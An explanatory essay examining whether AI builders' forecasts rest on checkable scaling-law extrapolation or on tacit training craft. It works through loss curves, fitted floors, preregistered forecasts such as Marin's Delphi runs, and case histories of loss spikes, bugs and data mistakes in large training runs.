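# Training craft and scaling-law extrapolation as grounds for AI builders' forecasts

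## Two kinds of insider knowledge

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Their leaders and researchers often predict what AI will be able to do years from now. People take these predictions seriously, partly because they assume the builders must know something others do not.

In one such prediction, from February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Later in the conversation he gave the ten-year figure as 95 or 99%. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to two years, maybe one to three. Amodei (2026) defines the phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology* as an AI smarter than a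 Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Claims like this, about how capable AI will be at some future date, are trajectory claims. The industry insiders who make them are builders, meaning people who train frontier models or lead companies that do. They usually justify a number like 90% by "insider knowledge", since there are no past countries of geniuses from which to calculate it. That phrase covers both a practised feel for making training runs work and a set of curves relating the computation that goes into a model to how good the model turns out. An outsider can recalculate the curves, but nobody can check the feel that way.

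### What training does

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pre-training starts with random parameters and a huge collection of text. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then scores the prediction against the token that actually came next. The score is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and a probability of 1% scores 4.6. The average score over the text is called the loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

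Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Before a run starts, engineers choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights. The recipe consists of the hyperparameters, the model's architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the data mix and the schedule.

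Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, and the program rewards the attempts that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. Fortune (2025) describes how companies use this trial and error to teach models to write out reasoning steps before they answer. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it described scaling up pre-training and scaling up reasoning as two separate axes of progress.

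That split complicates any trend line for compute, because the order of two models can depend on whether experiments are counted. The research group Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training and focused on those. But Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

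### The curve and the craft

Suppose a lab trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and gets losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase has cut the loss by 10%. If that continues, the next two tenfold increases should bring it to about 2.92 and 2.62. This is extrapolation, which means using a fitted curve beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. The second prediction is for a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest one trained, and it could easily be wrong. But the data and the method are both stated, so a chemist who has never trained a model can check the arithmetic and object that three points are not many.

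Formulas of this kind, fitted to real training runs, are called scaling laws. The word "law" is a little strong. Fortune describes them as empirical observations, very different from the laws of physics.

Training craft is practised judgement about recipes, instabilities and data that is hard to write down in full. Suppose an engineer is watching a large run in its third week. The loss is still falling, but its brief upward spikes are coming a little closer together than she likes, and the weight updates in one part of the network are slowly getting larger. She thinks the run is about to diverge, meaning that the loss will shoot up and the model will become useless, so she goes back to a copy saved the day before and lowers the learning rate. The spikes alone would not fully explain her decision to a colleague, because plenty of healthy runs have them.

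Builders need training craft. Amodei told Patel about a list he drew up in 2017 of the few things that matter in training. Most of the items are quantities such as compute and data, and the general message is that clever techniques matter little, but the last two items concern numerical stability, keeping the computation flowing smoothly. Builders also can't simply reuse old recipes for bigger runs. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4.

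A feel for training runs does not by itself imply a feel for what AI will be like in 2030. An engineer finds out within days whether a hunch about a run was good, and she has had hundreds of them corrected, but ten-year forecasting offers no such practice.

### Why craft is hard to check

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "We can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, also noted that a medical student who has memorised the symptoms in the textbook still has to learn at the bedside what they look like. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied tacit knowledge among physicists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Nobody he spoke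 to had managed it from written sources alone. They learned through visits, phone calls and people changing jobs. Even the laboratories that already had working lasers did not know which details mattered. One of them gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a laboratory that tried to follow this found the difficulties insuperable. An American group successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead.

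Results that depend on a hard-to-copy skill are hard to check, because a sceptic who fails to repeat one cannot tell whether the result is false or his own technique is bad. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow group's finding that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, ring for an extraordinarily long time. For about twenty years, no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. A Glasgow team came to believe it after a few days in the Moscow laboratory, before seeing a single high reading, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. They were right, and reproduced the result themselves in 1999.

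Trusting someone's craft can be sensible. But the Glasgow physicists had stood next to the people they trusted and watched them work, and someone listening to a chief executive on a podcast has no such evidence. The speaker may also lack the craft, because it is spread across a company's engineers and not all of it reaches the executives. When Patel asked what was holding back models that take in much longer texts, Amodei called it an engineering problem and said that he could no longer follow it at that level of detail, though he had known it in the days of GPT-3, around 2020.

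### Numbers that stay inside

Some insider knowledge comes from measurements that a lab has not published. In the same interview, Patel pointed out that RL has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with training time, so that each doubling of training time added about the same number of points. "We see that as well", he said, across a wide variety of RL tasks.

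A private measurement is a number or curve that a company holds but does not publish, including results from unreleased models. It is not tacit, since somebody at Anthropic presumably has a chart with labelled axes. But outsiders cannot see how many points are on the chart, how far it runs, or which tasks are missing from it, so they have to take it on trust, just like the engineer's hunch. Collins calls this "concealed knowledge", a category that also covers tricks of the trade that people keep to themselves or that journals have no room for. He classes it as tacit knowledge because a visit to the laboratory would reveal it. For judging forecasts, it is better to separate private measurements from tacit knowledge, because Anthropic could publish its chart for others to check, but no company can publish a hunch in a form that others can test.

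AI companies sometimes disclose only part of what they know. OpenAI showed a graph of how its o1 model's score on a mathematics contest rose with the amount of computation spent on answering, but the horizontal axis had no labels. The computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor complained about this in *Is AI progress slowing down?* Outside researchers had to reconstruct the scale.

Private measurements probably matter most for forecasts over a few months, because the models in question may already exist inside the company. Ma (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Amodei and Coxon both thought something terrifying could happen within months. Such a warning could come from a test result, a trend line or a general sense of dread, and a newspaper reader can't tell which.

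### Taking a ground away

We can test how much a forecast depends on a particular ground by removing that ground and seeing how far our confidence in the forecast falls. The size of the drop is a rough measure of the dependence, and if our confidence stays the same, the forecast didn't depend on that ground.

Narayanan and colleagues in effect applied this test in late 2024 when they argued that deep technical expertise matters little to AI forecasts, because the forecasts rest on "crude trend extrapolation" that others can do as well. They thought private information gave an advantage of a few months at most. The test also works on single sentences. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that if the scaling laws hold for only a year or two longer, the country of geniuses is likely to follow. This forecast depends on the scaling curves and requires no feel for training,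 though someone still had to judge that another year or two of scaling would be enough.

Removing a ground to see whether the forecast changes can mislead in two ways. If two grounds support the same claim, removing either one may change nothing and make both look irrelevant, so it helps to remove them together as well. The test should also remove craft from the argument, not from history. Every point on every scaling curve exists because engineers kept a training run stable, so removing craft from history would make any forecast based on those curves seem to depend on it. The test should ask whether someone who has never trained a model would make the same forecast from the same points. Craft may still matter to the forecast, because the curve continues only if someone finds a recipe that works at the next size, and an experienced builder may be better able to judge whether someone will.

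A forecast can also be split into direction, rate and date. Direction is whether models keep getting more capable as companies spend more on them, and rate is how fast they improve. Date is when they reach a particular level of capability, which depends on the rate, on how capable models are now and on the level chosen. People often agree about direction but disagree about dates. Patel, for example, said to Amodei that nobody disputes that human-level AI will arrive this century, and that the disagreement is over whether it is one year away or ten.

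The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and the chosen threshold. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. If this length doubles every four months, reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, takes between five and six doublings, or about 22 months. If it doubles every seven months, it takes 38. Reaching a full working year, 2,000 hours, takes 36 months at the faster rate and 63 at the slower. Forecasters who agree that the length will keep growing could therefore give dates from under two years to over five years away.

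The same distinction applies to Amodei's February numbers. His 90% for ten years requires the direction to be right and some threshold to be crossed eventually, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the rate. If the middle of his estimate is about three years, progress could run at a third of the speed he expects and still get there within ten. His even odds on one to three years require both the rate and his estimate of the remaining distance to be about right. A published trend could support most of the ten-year claim but much less of the three-year one, which would depend more on a private chart or an insider's sense of the next few models.

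## Fitting a scaling law and predicting a larger run

A builder's forecast starts by predicting loss from compute, the step with the best-tested formula. The imaginary lab whose three models had losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24 assumed that the next tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by another 10%. Real labs do something similar, but they use many more runs and have a harder time choosing which curve to fit.

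### A ladder of small runs

The lab first settles on a recipe, including rules for how settings such as the learning rate should change as models grow. It then picks a series of compute budgets, called a ladder, each several times larger than the last. A run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter requires about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) to process the text, and about four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters.

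A given budget can buy a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. So at each budget the lab trains several models of different sizes and keeps the lowest loss that any of them reaches. The usual formula for how these best losses fall with compute is

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

Here C is compute and L∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. For language it can't be zero, because even a perfect predictor would not always know which word a writer will choose next. The coefficient a sets the size of the remaining loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

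To fit the formula, a program guesses a value for L∞, subtracts it from every recorded loss, and plots the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of compute. The points lie on a straight line, with slope −α, only if the guess is right. The program tries many guesses and keeps the one whose line has the smallest errors. To predict a larger run, the lab puts that run's compute into the formula. Careful teams first leave the largest runs they have already trained out of the fit and check whether the formula predicts their losses.

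Labs mostly use these curves for budgeting. Before a very expensive run, a company wants to know what size of model to build and roughly how good it will be. Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) treats the split of compute between model size and data as the core of the subject. Forecasting AI several years ahead is a much more demanding use of the same curves.

### What the exponents mean

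Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published an early systematic study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that error fell as a power law in all four. They had no theory to explain the exponents.

Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to the loss of language models over many orders of magnitude of scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they found that loss fell with an exponent of about 0.076 in model size, 0.095 in data and 0.05 in compute. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have both said that the discovery of these laws led them to the present strategy of building ever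 larger systems.

An exponent of 0.05 means loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a cut of about a fifth. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

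L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Hoffmann's team's best value for L∞ was 1.69. They concluded that a lab should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, much more text than Kaplan's team had advised. The advice differed mainly because the two teams had set up their small runs differently. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

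*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives a single exponent for compute from the other two. If the lab always splits its compute optimally, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), which is about 0.15 for 0.34 and 0.28. This isn't directly comparable to Kaplan's 0.05, because Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss and Hoffmann's only to the part above the floor.

Including a floor in the formula changes forecasts a lot. Hoffmann's formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 lies above the floor of 1.69. A hundred times the compute would halve that 0.25 and lower the total to about 1.81, a cut of 6 or 7%. If the total instead fell at Kaplan's rate, it would reach 1.54, which is impossible under Hoffmann's formula because it is below the floor.

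### Choosing the curve

Suppose the true loss curve is L = 2 + C^(−0.1), where C is compute in arbitrary units and 2 is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Runs at C = 1, 10 and 100 then give losses of 3.00, 2.79 and 2.63. An analyst who doesn't know about the floor fits a pure power law to the first and last points and gets an exponent of about 0.03. At C = 10 that fit gives 2.81, close enough to the measured 2.79 that ordinary run-to-run noise could explain the gap.

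The analyst then extrapolates to C = 10,000. The power law gives a loss of 2.31, about 4% below the true value of 2.40. The true curve reaches 2.31 only at C = 133,000, so achieving the forecast loss would take thirteen times as much compute as planned. At C = 10 million, the power law gives a loss of about 1.9, which is below the floor of 2.

The obvious remedy is to include the floor in the fitted formula. With perfect measurements, this recovers L∞ = 2 exactly. But if the middle run comes out at 2.800 instead of 2.794, an error of 0.2%, the fitted floor drops to 1.71. If it comes out at 2.788, the floor rises to 2.18. The predictions for C = 10,000 change much less, to 2.37 and 2.43. A ladder can therefore give a decent forecast for a run a hundred times larger than its largest run, even when the fitted floor is very uncertain.

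Fits to real models can leave the floor uncertain. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models trained on particle-physics data, the fit put the floor at or below 0.2 and could not narrow it further, although the task certainly has one. The physicists used a floor near zero in their extrapolation and warned against reading it as the true limit. Chinchilla's floor is uncertain too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, refitted the formula and got a floor of about 1.82. On that fit, Chinchilla had only about 0.16 of removable loss left, a third less than on the original fit. Besiroglu's team also pointed out that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 runs.

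The choice of runs also affects the fit. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a pure power law between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, and notes that the fitted law can change with the compute range and training curves selected. Many labs save money by training every run at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fit to such runs can barely separate the effect of model size from the effect of data, because the two increase together and their exponents are nearly equal. The fit may still work for a bigger model at the same ratio, but I would not trust it for a model at another.

 

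The form of the curve is also open to dispute. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained about 1,000 small models and replaced Hoffmann's formula with one in which model size and data interact. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), Hoffmann's formula predicted losses that were too high for the largest models in a public set of runs. This error was pessimistic, the opposite of the analyst's mistake above. Standard error bars offer little protection because they assume that the formula is right. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) showed that they are too narrow once a forecast leaves the range of the data.

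Choosing a formula is therefore a judgement made before the data can settle the matter. It is mostly a statistician's judgement, though, since someone who has never trained a model can see that a curve without a floor will eventually give absurd predictions.

### GPT-4

The best-known advance prediction appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the methods it planned to use for GPT-4, fitted a power law to their final losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much compute as the small models. GPT-4's loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

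At Kaplan's exponent, a 10,000-fold increase in compute cuts the loss by more than a third, so guessing that GPT-4 would have the same loss as the small models would have been badly wrong. OpenAI also used models trained with 1,000 times less compute to predict the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

Other results were not predictable. One test, Hindsight Neglect, requires a model to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got bigger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

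The GPT-4 technical report has two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI published the loss prediction together with the result, so outsiders have to trust that the company made the prediction first and would have reported a miss. The chart also scales compute so that GPT-4 equals 1, and the report withholds the actual compute and model size. OpenAI credited the success to training methods that behave predictably at very different sizes, which took a lot of engineering to develop.

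### Forecasts made in public

Marin is an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, and its engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. It avoids the first weakness because the engineers post a predicted loss before each big run and let anyone watch the run live.

Their cleanest test is Delphi, a series of models trained with budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 operations. The team fitted a scaling law to the small models and registered a forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the card for one of the smaller models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although it was based on runs that used 300 times less compute.

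Marin's 0.2% error was small compared with the error from assuming that the big model would do no better than one trained with 300 times less compute. That assumption would have made the predicted loss about a fifth too high under Hoffmann's fit, or about a third too high under Kaplan's. At Kaplan's exponent, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about a 4% difference in compute, and a 1% error to about 20%.

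The team then trained a mixture of experts, a harder design in which only part of the model works on each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time. Liang's post, reproduced in Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), gave the preregistered loss as 2.252, and the run's loss was lower. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that the result was within 1% of the forecast. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that a second mixture-of-experts run, on ten trillion tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

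Marin's largest run, with 535 billion parameters and 23 billion active, started in August 2026 and finished on 5 November. By the usual count it took about 2.5×10^24 operations. Hall wrote in early September that it was tracking the predictions so closely that it felt boring. The public forecast again came from runs 300 times smaller, but Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) called it a lower bound on performance, because the team would keep improving the model during the run. That makes it a weaker test than Delphi's, since only a result worse than forecast would count against the curve. Partway through, the team also changed the data mix and lengthened the passages the model read, so any gap between forecast and result would have several possible causes.

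Marin's record seems at odds with the academic literature. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey which found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable. Marin's results probably differ in part because it designed its recipe for forecasting. Its engineers worked out how the learning rate should change with model size and the number of tokens, so that the 300-times-larger model would resemble the small ones in the relevant ways. A lab that reuses the settings from its small runs can't assume that resemblance.

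Company figures are less tidy. In September 2026 the AI company Magic published losses for one recipe at four compute levels, labelled e21 to e24 for the power of ten. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* lists losses of 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte on held-out mathematical reasoning. Bits per byte is a version of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

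The first three runs can be used to predict the loss of the fourth. They looked like a clean straight line, with loss falling by 0.120 and then 0.123, so there is no sign of a slowdown, and a fit with a floor would put the floor at zero. A power law through the three points predicts a loss of about 0.55 for the fourth run. The actual loss was 0.587, about 6% higher. The fitted line reaches that loss at a bit over four times the compute of the third run, but the label implies that the fourth run used ten times. The labels may be rounded, and the fourth run may have differed in ways the chart doesn't show.

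### Whether the line should continue

A forecaster would have more confidence in extrapolating if there were a reason for the line to be straight, and there are a few candidates. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) treats training as filling in a smooth surface from scattered examples. Adding examples shrinks the gaps between them, but in a space with many dimensions it takes a huge number of extra examples to shrink the gaps by much. That gives a power law with a small exponent. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that models learn many separate skills, the most common first. If the frequency of the skills follows a power law, the thousands of small jumps from learning each skill add up to what looks like a smooth curve.

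In both accounts, the line continues as long as the data has finer detail or rarer skills left to learn, but neither account predicts how much is left. A third account, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), examines individual training runs. It reports that loss improvement slows abruptly partway through training, and that larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. This helps explain why scale works, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will hold at untested sizes.

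The formula fails as compute approaches zero, where it gives an infinite loss. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over Delphi's 128,256 possible tokens has a loss of only about 11.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style work, concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes. The main evidence for extending the line one more step is therefore how well earlier extensions worked. They worked well over a few hundredfold of compute with an unchanged recipe, but a forecast that runs to 2030 assumes much more than that.

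### What an outsider can redo

An outsider can redo nearly everything for Delphi, because Marin has released the models, the data behind its charts and the code that rebuilds the training text. A reader can fit the curve with or without a floor, drop the largest runs and see how the forecast changes. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers do a version of this in a web browser, for the loss on mathematics text after a further stage of training. A slider sets the largest run in the fit, and as the reader lowers it, the predictions for the bigger held-out runs get worse until the fit breaks down. The page can also fit a pure power law, which is too optimistic at very large compute, as in the worked example.

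A data-centre GPU that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second could repeat one of the smallest Delphi training runs in about two hours, but the largest would take it eight years.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) gives a full list of losses and test scores for models of up to 17 billion parameters, so a reader can refit those too. Magic's four numbers allow little beyond the short exercise above. For GPT-4, an outsider can read points off a chart and check that they lie near a line, but cannot tell how much compute any of them took.

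In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He conceded that they would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026) published their own fit for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

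Extending the older line by six months would have given a fall of about 0.011, whereas the new slope gives 0.078. Because the trend is plotted against release dates, it combines the effects of bigger budgets and better recipes, and which of them caused the bend cannot be determined from the fit alone.

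## What training craft consists of and when it can be trusted

A scaling curve predicts the loss of a large training run, assuming the run works. Getting it to work is a separate job. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, one of the engineers behind the open model SmolLM3, says that most of the decisions that matter in that job never reach the published paper. Some teams do publish logbooks and retrospectives that include their mistakes.

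### Settings and recipes

Engineers rarely invent a training recipe from scratch. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, recommends copying something that already works. Meta built Llama 3 on Llama 2, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI took the design of Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3. Engineers who copy a recipe benefit from years of other people's debugging, but they usually don't learn what the bugs were.

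After that, the rule is to change nothing until a test shows that the change helps. The test is an ablation, a small training run that differs from the baseline in one choice. If the change helps, the engineers add it to the baseline and test the next idea against the new version. They can't test everything, because a recipe has dozens of parts that affect one another, so much of the craft is guessing which tests are worth the compute.

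Engineers have to choose some settings before they know everything those settings depend on. Most runs lower the learning rate according to a schedule, so the engineers must decide in advance how long the run will be. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes a Japanese project whose team had 270 billion tokens ready but expected more, so it set the schedule for a trillion and then cut the rate sharply at the end of the text it had. Marin's engineers started their 8-billion-parameter model without knowing the best recipe and planned to improve it along the way. They named the method after Tootsie Rolls, whose makers mix some of yesterday's batch into today's.

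OpenAI prepared far more thoroughly for GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, the team began about a year before the training run and checked that the benefit of each new feature persisted as models grew. Even so, different parts of the recipe scaled differently from what the team expected, and some changes made during the run helped more than anyone had predicted. Lockwood quotes one of the speakers saying that the estimated time to completion on the status tracker kept changing, from something like two years to "something tangible".

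### Spikes and divergence

Many training runs recover from a loss spike within a few steps, but others diverge and never recover. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that the loss spiked about twenty times while Google was training PaLM, its 2022 language model. To recover, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skipped the batches of text that came next.

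Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter OPT model in the same period, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures over two months, and the team cycled out more than 100 machines. At each manual restart, staff paused the run and tested the machines to find the bad ones. The loss also diverged several times, and the team recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early in the run, the engineers noticed that training was steadier with a tighter cap on the size of the gradient, the correction computed at each step, so they lowered the cap from 1.0 to 0.3. The *LLM-jp* team wrote two years later that nobody fully understood why losses diverge and that they had to handle it by trial and error. Their 26-day run happened to avoid any divergence they couldn't fix.

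The most detailed record of a struggle with loss spikes comes from Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. For about 70,000 steps the run looked normal, apart from having many more spikes than the 8-billion model. Because the run was public, outsiders weighed in. Some told the team it was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The engineers leaned towards carrying on because, according to Marin's working notes, the loss recovered quickly each time and the model was well ahead of the 8-billion one at equal compute. Both observations were correct, but neither turned out to be much help in predicting what would happen next.

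The team tried to stabilise the run by lowering the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, because gradients were normally about 0.2 and much larger ones tended to come just before a spike. Later it added a filter that shrank unusually large weight updates, and then another that skipped them. The spikes became milder but kept coming, and at step 80,000 they became unavoidable. The team then rebuilt the optimiser's internal records from the last good checkpoint, which it called necromancy, and the run stayed stable for a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimiser had the same result.

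A change to the architecture worked. The attention part of a language model compares a list of numbers for each token (a query) with lists for other tokens (keys), and the resulting scores can grow without limit. QK-norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the comparison. Marin added it at step 80,000 and kept the old weights. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again. That was a small number of tokens next to the 2.7 trillion already used, and the fix mostly took engineers' time. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the engineers were mostly working on other projects, whereas GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort.

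Other teams had already recommended QK-norm. Marin's engineers considered it at the start but left it out, with what they call "some hubris", because the 8-billion run and a 70-billion trial had been stable without it. They also point out that Meta trained larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have worked instead. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the best public comparison he could find, from the open model OLMo 2, also changes the position of another normalisation step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of QK-norm.

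### Bugs that leave the curve looking healthy

SmolLM3's training speed collapsed within hours of the start of the run. Hugging Face's engineers suspected the hardware and traced the slowdown to shared storage, which kept removing parts of a 24-terabyte dataset during training. They copied the data onto every machine, but sharp drops in speed continued. They wrongly suspected the hardware again. The same drops appeared on any single machine they tried, and got worse when the planned run was longer. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, which built an index that grew with the number of steps.

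The replacement loader made the loss noisier, which reminded the team of a shuffling bug it had found a few years earlier. The team checked and found that the new loader read long files straight through, so one long, badly written code file could fill a whole batch. An hour of reshuffling on each machine fixed the problem. Craft works best this way, when someone recognises a pattern and then checks it.

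The next bug gave no such hint, and for two days the loss fell smoothly and the test scores rose. But around the trillion-token mark, the model was scoring worse than the older SmolLM2, which had only 1.7 billion parameters, had at the same stage. The team could see this only because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints. It had already tested the new data and architecture, which left the code that splits a model across two GPUs. That code gave both parts the same random starting numbers instead of different ones. The engineers confirmed the bug by training a small model with and without the split, fixed it within a day, and restarted the run, losing a trillion tokens of training, or about two days on 384 GPUs.

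During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers also had a bug that would have been easy to ignore, a crash about once every hundred or thousand steps. The team voted on the likely cause, and Deciphr AI quotes one member as saying that the real one "got the least votes". It was an error in a summing function in PyTorch, a standard software library, on a code path that most programs never use. Fixing one line cleared up several problems that had seemed unrelated. The team's hunch was wrong, but it found the bug because it had a habit of pursuing small faults.

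Engineers watching a big run also get a lot of false alarms. Lockwood quotes an estimate that a run looks really bad and then turns out fine "probably about half the time", perhaps because the team was paranoid. Someone in the same conversation compared the job to reading tea leaves.

### Judging data quality

Ordinary intuition about what makes a good page can mislead people choosing training data. Scientific preprints are full of expert knowledge, but Hugging Face's playbook reports that adding them often doesn't improve a model and can make a small one worse, probably because their narrow academic style is unlike the varied writing that models learn most from. Published advice can fail too. Researchers had recommended that a quarter of the training text be computer code, on the grounds that code also helps with general reasoning. When Hugging Face tried 25%, scores on English tests fell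 noticeably. At 10%, they were no better than with no code, and the company kept the 10% only because it wanted a model that could program.

Small tests are less reliable for choosing data mixtures than for choosing architecture. A very small model may struggle with many languages that a bigger one learns easily, so Hugging Face tested its mixtures on the full 3-billion-parameter model, with shorter runs of 50 or 100 billion tokens. In earlier projects, it had also tried two automatic methods for choosing a mixture, but they tended to give more weight to whatever the dataset already had most of, and careful testing by hand did at least as well.

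Marin made two data mistakes in the last phase of training its 32-billion-parameter model. One was accidentally including the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the training mix. The model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with. The contamination lowered the score, instead of raising it as expected, because the leaked copies lacked the special tags that the standard test puts around calculations. The model had learned to give those tags a very low probability and did badly when they appeared. The team had already removed the file containing the questions from its preparation code, but an older copy was still on the cluster.

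The shuffling also went wrong. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change, so the engineers attributed the shift to the data rather than the model. Their shuffling method stepped through the dataset at equal intervals, which can put related neighbouring passages in the same batch. They fixed both problems and reran the phase, and the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model.

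### Turning craft into written rules

Part of this craft can now be done by calculation. For example, maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a set of rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones. Suppose a unit in a network adds up signals from 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. With Adam, a common optimiser, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it shifts in proportion to 1,000 times the learning rate. If engineers widen the layer to 10,000 inputs, the same learning rate shifts the sum ten times as far, and the best rate for the small model may ruin the large one's training. muP divides the learning rate for these weights by the width, and has matching rules for the other layers and the starting weights. The best learning rate before this division then stays about the same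 at every width.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. Without the rule, they would have had to search for settings on the large model or rely on someone's intuition.

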